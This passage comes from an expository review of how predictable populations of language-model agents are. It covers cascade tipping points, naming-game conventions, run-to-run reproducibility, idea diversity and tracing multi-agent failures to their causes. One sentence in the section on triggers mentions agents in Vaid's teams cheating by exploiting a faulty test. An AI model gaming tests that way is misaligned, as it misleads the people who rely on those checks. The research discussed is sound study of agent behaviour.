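The tipping points in the real populations were close to the predictions. On the denser random network, they ranged from 5.9% to 20.6% across the posts, against a predicted 5.8% to 21.1%. On the network with hubs, they ranged from 5.6% to 14.7%, slightly above the predicted 4.4% to 13.3%. Baumann and Starnini attribute such gaps to the limited size of the networks, which makes a sudden jump more gradual.

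The calculation also explains why the gun post could spread from so few seeds on the sparse network. Watts's condition for a cascade from a tiny seed is that each new sharer persuades, by itself, more than one further agent on average. That average was 0.79 for the gun post and between 0.03 and 0.33 for the others. At 0.79, a single sharer would not be enough to start a cascade, but a small group of seeds could be. The calculation predicted that 1.6% of agents would be needed as seeds, while the real populations needed about 3%, or about 14 more agents.

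Watts found that hubs make a network less vulnerable to random shocks when everyone has the same fractional threshold. But among these agents, the network with hubs tipped more easily than the random network of similar density. One likely reason is that well-connected agents needed a smaller fraction of their neighbors to share before they did. The two results are only loosely comparable, because Watts started cascades with a single adopter.

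The predictions fit the police post less well. It spread slightly earlier than predicted, and on both random networks the populations were closer to a prediction that ignored the number of contacts. This is odd, because the agents saw only the post and the two numbers. Measurement error may be part of the reason, since only a few of the measured probabilities matter much on a sparse network, and each could easily be wrong by three percentage points.

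### Predictions that ignore the number of contacts

Most earlier predictions of this kind, including those of De Marzo and colleagues, used one response for every agent. That works when all agents see the same number of others. To find out how much accuracy this loses on a network, Baumann and Starnini averaged their measured responses over all the numbers of contacts that occurred, then repeated the calculation with that average.

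For three of the posts, the averaged response made cascades spread too easily on every network. The error was largest on the network with hubs, where agents with at least ten contacts were 11% of the population but accounted for 94% of the average. The average agent therefore behaved like a hub, and a seed of 1% or less was enough to set off a large cascade.

For the gun post on the sparse network, the prediction erred in the opposite direction. With one sharer among three contacts, the averaged response was 45%, while the measured response was 82%. The prediction missed the large cascade and was too low by up to 50 percentage points.

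Weighted averages reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Over the 12 combinations of post and network, the simple average changed the predicted final size by an average of 14 percentage points. Weighting each response by how many agents had that number of contacts reduced this to 9 points, and weighting by how often a link led to such agents reduced it to 7.6.

Giving every agent the response of an agent with 155 contacts was worse in nearly every case. If agents applied that response to the fraction of sharers, every network tipped with the smallest seed tested, 0.5%. If they applied it to the number of sharers, the post hardly spread at all.

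Differences in how many contacts agents had caused much of the error. Baumann and Starnini started with a network in which every agent had seven contacts, where averaging adds no error, and moved links so that some agents had more contacts than others. The average stayed at seven, but the error rose to between 17 and 30 points, depending on the post. They also looked for a correction factor that could be calculated from the network alone, but none existed, because the ratio of the error to a post's overall dependence on degree differed by a factor of about two between posts on the same network.

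### Small errors near a tipping point

Even a calculation that uses the right variables contains some measurement error, and a cascade can multiply it. Suppose that the measured responses are slightly too high, so that the calculation wrongly counts one more link as leading to a sharer. If each newly active link activates *G*′ others on average, the effects add up like the adopters in a chain whose reproduction number is *G*′:

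1 + *G*′ + *G*′² + … = 1 / (1 − *G*′)

Physicists call this quantity the susceptibility. *G*′ is the slope of the right-hand side of the equation for *q*, so anyone who can solve the equation can also calculate it. If the measurements make that side wrong by 0.2 percentage points, the effect on *q* is:

| *G*′ | Susceptibility | Error in *q* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.4 points |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 points |
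| 0.99 | 100 | about 20 points |

At the tipping point, *G*′ reaches 1 and the formula gives an infinite error. The real error is finite, but we may predict a small cascade when the population has a huge one. The formula is an approximation that holds only for small errors, and in one of Baumann and Starnini's tests it overestimated a large error by about a third.

Reducing random error tenfold takes 100 times as many queries, which would mean about 200 million per post if researchers repeated every measurement. They could avoid most of these queries by concentrating on the combinations of *m* and *k* that agents encounter near the tipping point.

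A tipping point can be easier to predict than the outcome close to it. A forecaster might know that a post tips at about 10% of agents, give or take half a percentage point. The forecaster could then confidently predict the outcome at 5% or 15%, but not at 10%.

Chance also affects the final size near the jump. In some populations there, the standard error of the average final size over 100 runs was as high as four percentage points. This implies that single runs typically differed from the average by about 40 points, because some cascades spread widely and others died out.

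Research on human cascades suggests how much harder it is to predict a single run. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) used data on 852 million tweets to predict how often Twitter users would repost links. Their best model explained 48% of the variation in cascade size. They then simulated cascades on a network of seven million people, where they could control how much the forecaster knew. An otherwise perfect model explained about 80% of the variation when the forecaster's estimates of a post's reproduction number were typically off by 20%, and less than 60% when they were off by 30%.

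*Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents facing binary outcomes* (2011) reports similar limits for simulated agents with thresholds. A few facts about the seeds and their neighbours explained an average of 32% of the variation between runs on random networks and 46% on networks with hubs. Baumann and Starnini's task was easier in this respect because they predicted an average over many runs.

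### What the agreement proves

The close match between prediction and population was partly guaranteed, as Baumann and Starnini acknowledge. Their agents had no memory of earlier decisions and received only the post and two numbers. Each answer was therefore a random draw with probability *f*(*m*, *k*), so replacing the model with random draws of the same probability should make no difference. The experiment still tested whether 200 queries per measurement were enough and whether the equation worked on networks of 1,000 agents. Its most useful finding, which could not have been derived from the mathematics, is that the number of contacts has to be measured.

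The result also comes from one small model, one prompt and four political posts. Nobody has tested whether the unusual response to the gun post would persist if the wording changed. Populations that mix different models would need many more measurements. Laustsen and Popa (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, found that how readily one model persuades another depends on the particular pair, and that neither size nor consistency when tested alone reliably predicts it. Seven models make 42 pairs, counting each direction separately.

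A proof from November 2026 explains why researchers have to measure agents' responses as well as how often they act. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes two people who each choose 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, then choose again. Anna always repeats her first choice. If Ben can't see it, he repeats his own, so they match half the time. If he can see it, they always match when he copies her and never match when he does the opposite, so the rate of matching rises or falls by 50 percentage points.

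Both Bens choose 1 exactly half the time in every round, whether or not they can see Anna's choice. A simulation could therefore reproduce how often each person takes each action and still get the direction of the collective effect wrong. Baumann and Starnini's method would avoid this error because it records how an agent responds to what others have done. The proof is a problem for simulations that researchers have checked only against average behaviour, such as the percentage of people who say yes in a survey.

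Zheng and colleagues also tested language models on 30 classic social science experiments. They scored each model by the share of results in the right direction minus the share in the wrong direction. The best model scored 0.847 when asked to predict the human result and 0.453 when its agents acted out the experiment. Scores for acting out experiments on networks and communication averaged 0.011, little better than guessing. These tests compare agents with people, so they don't show that agents are hard to predict from measurements of the agents themselves.

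*Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a reanalysis of 9,455 published runs in which 32 agents discussed a question. As in his earlier study, Itkin simulated the group using formulas fitted to the agents' decisions. Including the opinions of an agent's neighbours improved predictions of its next opinion in all 16 settings and improved forecasts of the group on average. Adding the past opinions of the agent and its neighbours improved the individual predictions in 15 settings but did not clearly improve the group forecasts.

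In one setting, which Itkin picked out because the contrast was so clear, a formula that left out the neighbours predicted individuals less accurately than one that included them, but predicted the group much more accurately. Its average error in the share of agents holding each opinion was about 9 percentage points, compared with 27 for the formula with neighbours. When a formula simulates a group, its earlier predictions become the inputs for later ones, so small errors can lead to situations that the real agents never reached. Accurate predictions of single decisions therefore don't guarantee an accurate group forecast, which researchers have to check separately.

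### Forecasts for agents that remember

Answering this question requires blind forecasts, which researchers write down before they run the population. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) reports such forecasts for groups of 12 agents with short memories. Forecasts based on the agents' earlier behaviour in a group were within one percentage point, whereas a prediction based on an agent tested alone missed a group's ordinary behaviour by 18 points. Researchers may therefore need to let agents with memory interact before measuring them.

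A harder test would use agents that keep notes for weeks and can follow or unfollow one another. Changing links complicate the calculation because the weights *w*(*k*) no longer stay fixed and agents may choose contacts who already agree with them. Memory makes each decision depend on earlier ones, so multiplying the chances of declining no longer gives the right *F*. Memory also increases the number of queries needed. If an agent's answer depended on whether it had shared each of the last five posts, every measurement would have to be repeated for 32 possible histories, and two million queries would become 64 million.

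Researchers could keep the cost down by adding one ingredient at a time, as Baumann and Starnini suggest, and stopping when the forecast matches the population. They should test starting points both near a predicted tipping point and far from it, and compare their forecasts with simple guesses. In five of Itkin's 16 settings, a formula that used the neighbours' opinions predicted the group no better than assuming that no agent would change its opinion. If forecasts for agents with memory and changing links regularly beat such guesses on several models, the physicists' method would apply to agents much more like those people use. If the forecasts kept failing far from any tipping point, even after researchers had measured everything the agents could see and remember, the pessimists would have much better evidence than they have now.

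## Do larger populations and repeated runs give regular outcomes?

Repeated runs of the same agent population usually resemble each other much more in their totals and averages than in details such as which agents talk to each other. Large groups tend to be more predictable than small ones. But researchers have mostly found these regularities with the model, prompt and starting point fixed, and some regularities disappeared when the model or prompt changed.

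### Early luck that lasts

A forecaster who cannot predict a single run may still be able to predict the range of results over many runs. The Pólya urn is a simple example. The urn starts with one white ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times.

The share of white balls eventually settles, because each new ball can change it less as the urn fills. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, one more can move the share by at most a tenth of a percentage point. But the share settles at a different value each time, and every value between 0% and 100% is equally likely. We can't predict where a particular urn will settle, but we can predict that about 100 urns in 1,000 will settle between 40% and 50% white.

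This is called path dependence, and it doesn't require chaos. If the first ball drawn is white, the urn then holds two white balls and one black, and the final share of white averages 67%. If the first ball is black, it averages 33%. The first draw creates this 33-point gap, which on average never grows. Early draws matter more only because the urn starts with so few balls. If it starts with 50 of each colour, the final share will typically be within about 5 points of an even split.

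Path-dependent systems are also easier to forecast than chaotic ones. Once the urn holds 100 balls, a forecaster can usually predict its final share to within about ten percentage points, however many draws remain. In a chaotic system, watching the early steps helps only up to the forecast horizon.

People's choices can be path-dependent too when they see what is already popular. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market*, let 14,341 participants download songs they had not heard before. Some participants chose without knowing what others had done, while the rest could see earlier participants' choices. The researchers ran several copies of the market in parallel, so the same song had several chances to become a hit.

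Salganik and colleagues found that social influence widened the gap between hits and flops and made success harder to predict. The best songs seldom flopped and the worst seldom became hits, but almost any other outcome was possible. Someone who had seen only one of the markets might have thought that its hits were bound to succeed.

### The naming game

The naming game is a standard way to study how a population reaches agreement with nobody in charge. In the classical version, each agent keeps a list of names for an object. Two agents meet at random, and one offers a name from its list. If the listener already has that name, both delete all their other names. If not, the listener adds it to its list.

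*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) reports that agents first collect many competing names, then pairs of agents begin to agree, and finally one name quickly takes over. The number of meetings needed to reach consensus grows in proportion to *N*^(3/2), where *N* is the number of agents. A group ten times as large therefore needs about 32 times as many meetings, or about three times as many per agent.

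Language-model agents tend to agree sooner than agents in the classical game. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), the classical game took a median of 2,076 meetings to reach agreement. Every model that reached agreement was two to 28 times faster.

Flint and colleagues used a version with only two words. Two agents meet at random and each picks a word at the same time. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Each agent starts with an empty memory and remembers its last five meetings. Its prompt doesn't mention a wider population.

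Because this memory is short and a meeting can go only four ways, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories, including the empty one. The researchers recorded how likely each of four models was to pick each word for every possible memory, then used those probabilities to simulate groups of any size. They also ran groups of real models in three cases, and the results closely matched the simulations.

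Groups of 24 agents playing a matching game often settled on labels that their initial preferences did not suggest. Groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents amplified an existing preference for "Mexican" over "American". Agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" settled on "African" more often. Agents that initially preferred "straight" to "gay" settled on "gay" more often. The words were only labels in the game, so these results don't show what the agents would say about people.

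Single agents had nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his" whichever model they used, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents tended towards "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents tended towards "his".

Outcomes became more certain as groups grew. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", 62.6% of runs ended on "African" in the smallest groups shown, and this share rose to 72.0%, 98.1% and then 100% in larger groups. Two Llama agents were enough to make the result certain for "short" and "tall", but Qwen needed about 10,000 agents for "Black" and "White". Group size could also change which word was favoured. Llama groups reversed their members' preference for "straight" only when they had at least six agents, so a test with four agents would have given the wrong prediction for larger groups.

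### Why size can bring certainty

A small group is like an urn with few balls. One or two lucky matches at the start can put the same word into most agents' memories, and the rest soon follow. In a large group no single meeting matters much, so chance averages out and the population follows a path that researchers can calculate. If *x*(*k*) is the share of agents with memory *k*, then

rate of change of *x*(*k*) = −*x*(*k*) + Σ *x*(*i*) × *x*(*j*) × *P*(*k*; *i*, *j*)

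Here *P*(*k*; *i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent with memory *i* has memory *k* after meeting an agent with memory *j*, and Σ sums over all pairs of memories. The first term counts agents whose memory stops being *k*, and the second counts those whose memory becomes *k*.

Agreement on a word is stable if a population returns to it after a small departure. Flint and colleagues found that, for GPT-4o and Phi-4, agreement on either word was stable for all 11 pairs they tested. A large GPT-4o population that already used "White" would therefore keep using it unless something, such as a committed minority, caused it to switch. Large groups always settle on "African" because all the agents start with empty memories, and from that starting point the population moves toward "African".

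The outcome is therefore certain only for a given starting point. If a company gave a new population the notes of the previous one, the new population might settle on the other word every time. History would still matter in a large group, but the company could inspect that history, unlike the chance meetings that decide the outcome in a small group.

Some large groups never agreed. Larger groups of Llama agents were less likely to agree on either "old" or "young", or on either "less" or "more". The equation also accounts for this. For "less" and "more", for example, agreement on either word was unstable.

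*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) questions whether a word that always wins is a convention. Driving on one side of the road is a convention because countries could have chosen the other side. If every large population of the same agents settles on the same word, the paper does not count the result as a norm, even though a small population of those agents might have one.

Groups that mix models show a different regularity. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), which covered seven model families, the stronger model's preferred name took over. The proposed explanation is that agents repeat the name most common in their memory, and larger models do so more consistently. It is unclear whether anyone can measure this tendency outside the group and use it to predict the winner before the game starts.

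### Large groups that lose agreement

De Marzo and colleagues found that large groups of most models cannot become unanimous, which seems to contradict these results. Flint and colleagues point out that De Marzo's agents read a list of everybody's opinions, while agents in the naming game met one partner at a time.

This probably explains much of the difference. De Marzo's agents followed the majority less reliably as the list grew longer. In the naming game, an agent in a population of 10,000 gets the same kind of prompt as an agent in a pair, so group size can't weaken its response. The comparison doesn't show why a longer list had this effect.

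The two experiments also defined agreement differently. De Marzo and colleagues required every agent to hold the same opinion at once, while Flint and colleagues required a match in 98% of recent meetings, which allows each agent to use the other word about 1% of the time. By that looser standard, De Marzo's agents could agree in a group of any size if their majority force β was above about 2.3, compared with the 3.5 needed for unanimity among 1,000 agents.

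Rewards and memory may also matter. Agents in the naming game earn points for matching and usually have a record of recent successes with one word, while De Marzo's agents had neither. A fair test would keep De Marzo's prompt but show each agent the opinions of only ten randomly chosen others, in groups of 50 and 5,000. If the larger group then agreed as readily as the smaller one, the length of the list would be the main explanation.

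A large group with a β below 1 does not reach agreement, but it predictably stays very close to an even split. When β is above 1 and the agents have no preference, each side is equally likely to gain the majority, however many agents there are. A larger population makes the winner predictable only if something favours one side, such as a slight preference or a head start.

### The same game with a different prompt

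Published descriptions of these experiments don't fully specify the prompts, and the choice of prompt can affect the results. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) rebuilt a naming game by Flint Ashery and colleagues and changed one detail at a time. Groups of 24 agents chose between the letters M and Q, and each version ran 20 times. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the original study had not used.

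| Version | Runs ending on M | Rounds until 95% of meetings matched |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 35% | 16.1 |
| Memory written as a story | 45% | 15.6 |
| Memory written as computer data | 30% | 17.6 |
| Oldest meeting listed first | 45% | 19.9 |
| Score covers the whole game | 35% | 14.9 |
| Every agent paired in each round | 55% | 19.4 |
| Different rule for unreadable answers | 35% | 15.3 |
| Model addressed as the player | 100% | 5.3 |

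The original prompt asked the model to act as an outside observer and say what "Player 1" should choose. When Downes and colleagues addressed the model as the player instead, all 20 runs ended on M and reached agreement about three times as fast. Someone who overlooked the observer instruction when rebuilding the experiment would have concluded that the outcome was certain, although it was close to 50/50 under the original prompt.

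The experiment is strong evidence that one change of wording mattered for this model. The other changes made no detectable difference, but 20 runs are too few to rule out an effect. A result of 35% in 20 runs is consistent with a true rate from 18% to 57%.

Initial preferences were again a poor guide to the final outcome. With an empty memory, the model picked M 68% of the time in the baseline and 59% of the time when it was the player, yet only the player version always ended on M.

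Downes and colleagues also reviewed 28 published simulations. In 77% of cases, a reader could not have worked out how the researchers built their prompts or interpreted the model's answers, and no paper fully described its main call to the model. They also mention a more basic dispute, in which Barrie and Törnberg argued that models may reproduce the naming game's results because the game was in their training data, and Flint Ashery and colleagues replied that the effect persisted under their controls.

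### Ten copies of one society

Agents in the naming game make one simple choice, so their regularity might not extend to agents that write freely and keep long memories. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 50 agents running on a Qwen model. Each agent had a fixed persona and a memory that it wrote itself. The agents could post publicly, send private messages and join group chats. They had no task and chose whom to contact.

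The researchers ran this world ten times from the same starting point, for about 70 hours each. The runs could differ only through random token choices and the timing of the agents' turns.

In every world, agents contacted many others at first and then stayed in contact with only a few. The researchers counted a pair as lasting once it had been in contact for seven hours in a row. A pair that was talking but not yet lasting had a 57% chance of falling silent in the next hour and a 4% chance of becoming lasting. Lasting pairs had an 81% chance of continuing for another hour.

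Alisch and colleagues classified 32 of 37 measures of the society as stable, but their criterion was lenient. A measure passed if its standard deviation across worlds was less than 71% of its average, so one that averaged 10 could have a standard deviation of 7 and still pass. However, 23 of the 31 stable measures they reported in detail had a standard deviation below 25% of the average. The five measures that failed, such as the tendency to befriend agents from the same region, had averages close to zero, so even small variations made them fail.

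Some of the same pairs also formed in different worlds. Fifty agents make 1,225 possible pairs, and about 81 of these became lasting in each world. Twenty-three pairs became lasting in at least four of the ten worlds, compared with 3.5 expected if every pair were equally likely. Part of the excess arose because some agents had more lasting partners than others. When the researchers shuffled the partners but kept each agent's number of partners the same, the expected number rose to 12.2, still well below 23.

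This is good evidence that certain agents tend to pair up, but the tendency is weak. Of the 544 pairs that lasted in at least one world, 370 did so in only one. Based on these counts, a pair that lasted in one world had about an 11% chance of lasting in any given other world, compared with 6.6% for a pair picked at random and about 9% if only sociability mattered. One run is therefore a fairly good guide to how quickly pairs form and break up in the next, but a poor guide to which pairs will last.

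The recurring pairs did not carry over to another model. When Alisch and colleagues gave the same personas to Llama 4 Scout and ran ten more worlds, no pair lasted in four or more of them, although about two such pairs were expected from shuffling. Three other sets of personas also produced no more recurring pairs than expected from shuffling, but this evidence is weaker because the researchers ran only five worlds for each set, and five worlds of the original society were also too few to reveal the effect.

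In some societies, it hardly makes sense to ask whether the same pairs form in repeated runs, because when agents pair with nearly everyone, the same pairs are bound to recur. Agents on Gemini 3.8 Flash had lasting contact with an average of 39 of the 49 others, and agents on GLM-4.5-Air with 23, compared with about three in the original society.

First impressions had a somewhat more consistent effect across set-ups. In the original society, pairs whose first messages had a similar and unusually strong emotional tone were about 1.24 times as likely as the average pair to become lasting in any hour. The effect also appeared with two other sets of personas and in the single GLM world, but not with a third set of personas or in the ten Llama worlds. Alisch and colleagues therefore limit their claims about reproducibility to repeated runs of one set-up.

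### Different words, similar ideas

The regularity of repeated runs is compatible with the evidence that a single changed token can send two runs' texts in different directions, because two texts can share few sentences and still cover the same ideas.

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) measured both words and ideas. They had three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds without a topic or task, and ran this three times for each of five models. To compare meanings, they used a program to turn each text into a list of numbers, then measured the distance between the lists. The distance is near 0 for texts with the same meaning and often close to 1 for unrelated texts.

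The agents kept using new words, but the second half of a conversation was on average only 0.192 away from its first ten rounds. Separate runs also stayed fairly close together. On matched topics, human discussions on Reddit scored 0.14 higher than the agents' on the measure of movement within a conversation.

Kong and colleagues call this semantic collapse, which overstates the change. They also used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set of texts contains. For fifty texts, it ranges from 1 if they are identical to 50 if they are completely unrelated. Divided by the number of texts, the score fell by only 0.020 between the early and late parts of a conversation, while the gap between people and agents was 0.313. The results are therefore better evidence that the conversations were narrow by human standards than that they narrowed sharply as they went on.

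None of the 13 remedies that Kong and colleagues tried reliably made the conversations less narrow. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 gave Phi-4 a vocabulary about 36 times as large, but reduced the movement within a conversation from 0.15 to 0.02. Training a model to be more diverse made separate runs differ more, but only because each run repeated its own nonsense. A single model talking to itself levelled off similarly, so interaction may not be what keeps the conversations narrow.

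By contrast, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found that how a group is organised matters a good deal. Their agents, mostly running on DeepSeek-V3, wrote 1,000 research proposals under each arrangement. Groups of junior researchers with equal status had a Vendi score, a measure of diversity, of 8.08, compared with 4.65 for teams of experts from different fields. An AI judge gave the experts' proposals slightly higher quality scores, 8.50 out of 10 against 7.88.

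Larger groups added little variety. Diversity per agent, measured by the Vendi score, fell from 1.03 in groups of three to 0.47 in groups of seven, so four extra agents raised the total only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Having agents write down their ideas before reading anyone else's helped at the start, and splitting them into subgroups sustained criticism for longer.

Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the structure of interaction, but Kong and colleagues saw a similar plateau without any interaction. Both could be right if the model limits the range of ideas and the group's organisation affects how much of that range the agents explore. Chen and colleagues also found that agents on GPT-5.1 tended to stay in the same narrow region under every arrangement tested, which supports this explanation.

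A decision can be unpredictable even when the discussion is narrow. Committees that debate three options for funding health care can go over the same few arguments in every run and still recommend different options from one run to the next. These runs would look alike on a measure of meaning, but counting their recommendations would show the difference.

Variety within a run can also change independently of variety between runs. In Chen's experiments, the ideas within a single session became more varied over successive rounds, even though separate sessions under some arrangements produced very similar proposals. Someone watching one session might have greatly overestimated the variety that fifty would produce.

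### How many runs, and what to report

Answering this question requires running the same population many times, which is still rare. Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, cite reviews that found nearly all such studies report a single run. They simulated a technology forum on the site Voat 30 times and compared the runs with 30 separate months of the real forum.

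The number of users and new posts matched the real forum well, partly because the researchers had set the population and its activity using data from other months of the same forum. Comments were too frequent. Hostile language was also too common on average, but this varied by type of post: opening posts were much more hostile than real ones, while replies were less hostile.

Researchers should therefore report several levels of detail for the same runs: totals such as the share of agents adopting a behaviour, patterns of contact, the actions of particular agents, and what agents write. Alisch's society would look regular if researchers reported only the rate at which pairs broke up, and mostly irregular if they reported only which pairs lasted.

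The number of runs needed depends on how small a difference or how rare an outcome researchers want to detect. If an outcome occurs in 35% of runs of one version and 55% of runs of another, they need roughly 95 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a population does something harmful in 1% of runs, a test of 20 runs has an 82% chance of missing it, and researchers need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

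For agents with short memories, this is practical. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reuses probabilities that Flint and colleagues already measured, so its simulations need no new queries to a model. Running live models requires far more resources. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) reports 432 runs with live agents across 24 combinations of network and memory, or 18 runs for each. If half of 18 runs end in agreement, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 71%.

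A useful experiment would run groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents with lasting memories at least 100 times each, then repeat this with another model, a reworded prompt and a different starting point. If results varied less between runs as the groups grew, with every model and prompt, operators could plan around the typical outcome of a large population. If each change of model or wording produced a different typical outcome, operators would have to repeat the measurements whenever they updated the system.

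## Can a collective outcome be traced to its causes?

Researchers can test a claim about what caused an outcome in a population of agents by changing one message and rerunning the population, which is rarely possible with people. Most attributions still come from reading the record of what happened, which is only moderately reliable. In a widely used test, the best automated methods of 2026 identified the responsible agent in about two-thirds to three-quarters of failures, but identified the exact step responsible in only a third to a half.

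### Triggers, conditions and mechanisms

Someone who asks why a riot happened may want to know what set it off, what allowed it to spread, or how riots of that kind work. In Granovetter's crowd, with thresholds from 0 to 99, the person with threshold 0 sets off the riot by breaking a window. The riot can spread because no threshold in that range is missing. The mechanism is that each person joins once the number of people already rioting reaches their threshold, and it would produce a riot again in any crowd with a similarly unbroken sequence of thresholds.

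Removing the trigger prevents one riot but leaves the crowd prone to another. If the police arrest the person with threshold 0 beforehand, the other 99 do not riot. If a stranger then breaks a window, all 99 riot. Persuading the person with threshold 1 to wait for two others would have prevented any lone window-breaker from starting a riot.

Agent teams have the same problem. If an operator had shut down the first agent to cheat in one of Vaid's teams, the faulty test and the acceptance sentence would have remained, and another agent would probably have started cheating soon.

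### Outcomes that only a simulation can derive

In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau calls a property of a whole system weakly emergent if it follows from the complete facts about the parts but can be derived only by simulation, which means working through every local interaction step by step. This is a more modest meaning than the word sometimes carries, since people also call a collective outcome emergent to suggest that nobody could explain it from the parts.

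Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. One pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, grows wildly and throws off smaller patterns that glide across the grid. It stops growing after 1,103 steps, and he argues that the only way to find that out is to run the game.

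Weakly emergent systems, like Wolfram's irreducible ones, can be predictable in outline. In a variant of the Game of Life where cells need exactly two living neighbours both to survive and to come to life, almost any starting pattern grows into an endlessly changing mass. Anyone who has watched a few runs can predict this growth, but has to simulate a run to get its exact pattern. Similarly, it is probably possible to predict the size of the final majority in De Marzo's groups without simulating them, but not the order in which particular agents change opinion.

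*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports that Joshua Epstein, a pioneer of agent-based simulation, saw weak emergence as an attempt to preserve a "mystery gap" between the parts and the whole, and that others have said it describes only the limits of our knowledge. Bedau answers the second objection by saying that his definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. Even an immensely fast calculator would have to go through all the steps. This makes the definition clear but hard to apply, because failing to find a shortcut doesn't prove that there isn't one. Tabatabaei Ghomi also denies that the lack of a shortcut guarantees emergence.

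In Bedau's account, weakly emergent outcomes have ordinary causes, because everything that happens in the group results from what the agents and their surroundings do to one another. These causes may be numerous and hard to separate, but anyone investigating a failure can still look for them with a suitable experiment.

### Does reproducing an outcome explain it?

A simulation that reproduces an outcome shows that its mechanism could have caused that outcome, but a different mechanism might reproduce it equally well. For example, random choice was enough to reproduce the crowding on the German wikis, but this didn't show that the real agents chose at random.

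An exact replay explains even less by itself. If 50 agents exchange 10,000 messages and then together make a bad decision, replaying all the messages will reproduce the decision without showing which messages mattered. To explain the decision, we need to know what would have changed it.

Jake Hofman, Amit Sharma and Duncan Watts argued in 2017 that social scientists should also judge explanations by how well they predict cases that were not used to construct them, because it is easy to tell a convincing story about an event after it has happened. They also wanted researchers to establish how predictable a system can be at best. In the music markets that Salganik and colleagues ran, for instance, no explanation could have predicted every hit, but a good one might have predicted how much the hits would vary between markets.

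Successful prediction does not prove that an explanation is correct. A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. In one of Itkin's settings, the formula that left out the neighbours' influence gave the better group forecast. A stricter test is to predict what will happen after a deliberate change. Someone who thought that falling barometers cause storms would wrongly predict a storm after pushing the needle down by hand.

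### Changing one message and rerunning

An investigation usually starts with the logs. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes agents that had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. Because the log contained both the program's output and the agent's reading of it, anyone reading it could see where the error began.

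Many logs leave out what the agents read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 184 failures recorded without the agents' inputs and judged that developers could not reliably identify the cause in at least 21% of them. They then collected 220 failures with complete records. For 30% of these, an automated method found the step that experts had blamed. This fell to 17% when the researchers hid the inputs and the description of the system.

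Reading a log produces a suspect. To test it, researchers can restore the population to the moment before the suspect message, replace the message with a corrected one and let the agents continue. Because agents behave partly at random, they need to do this many times, and to rerun the original message as often for comparison:

effect of the message = share of failures with the original − share of failures with the correction

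If 14 of 20 reruns fail with the original message and 5 of 20 with the correction, the estimated effect is 45 percentage points.

Leaving out the comparison can produce many false causes. Suppose a team fails 70% of the time whatever one of its agents says at a certain step. If that message is changed, a single rerun still has a 30% chance of succeeding. Someone who changed 50 such irrelevant messages, one at a time, and reran the team once after each change would find about 15 apparent causes.

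### When either error would have been enough

Changing one message at a time can also miss real causes. Suppose a company cancels an order if either its stock agent or its credit agent reports a problem, and both wrongly report one. Correcting either report alone would still leave the order cancelled, so neither would appear to be a cause.

| Stock agent | Credit agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Cancelled |
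| Corrected | Wrong | Cancelled |
| Wrong | Corrected | Cancelled |
| Corrected | Corrected | Shipped |

When two agents each send a message containing an error, and either error is enough to cause a cancellation, correcting only one message does not prevent it. A test that changes one message at a time will therefore not identify either error as a cause. The test has to correct both messages to show that the errors caused the cancellation.

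The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides responsibility in such cases. It starts with both agents correct, introduces their errors one at a time in every possible sequence, and averages the difference each error makes. Whichever error comes first cancels the order and the other adds nothing, so each agent gets half the blame.

However, equal shares of blame can hide how many agents an engineer has to correct, which the table of results shows. Under the original rule, the engineer has to correct both agents to save the order. If the company cancelled only when both agents objected, correcting one would be enough. The agents would still get half the blame each, because each error would make a difference only when it came last.

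Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Twenty suspect messages have more than a million combinations, and each needs several reruns. They form only 190 pairs, so testing pairs is a reasonable compromise if researchers accept that they may miss a cause involving three or more messages. *POIROT* (2026) allows for joint causes, because its method can select several components and its answer counts as correct only if it includes exactly the right ones.

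### How well automated methods do

Zhang and colleagues began the systematic study of automated failure attribution in 2025 with the benchmark Who&When. It contains 58 failures of Magentic-One, a hand-built team with fixed roles, and 126 failures of teams that a program assembled. Experts labelled each failure with the responsible agent and the decisive step, defined as the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success.

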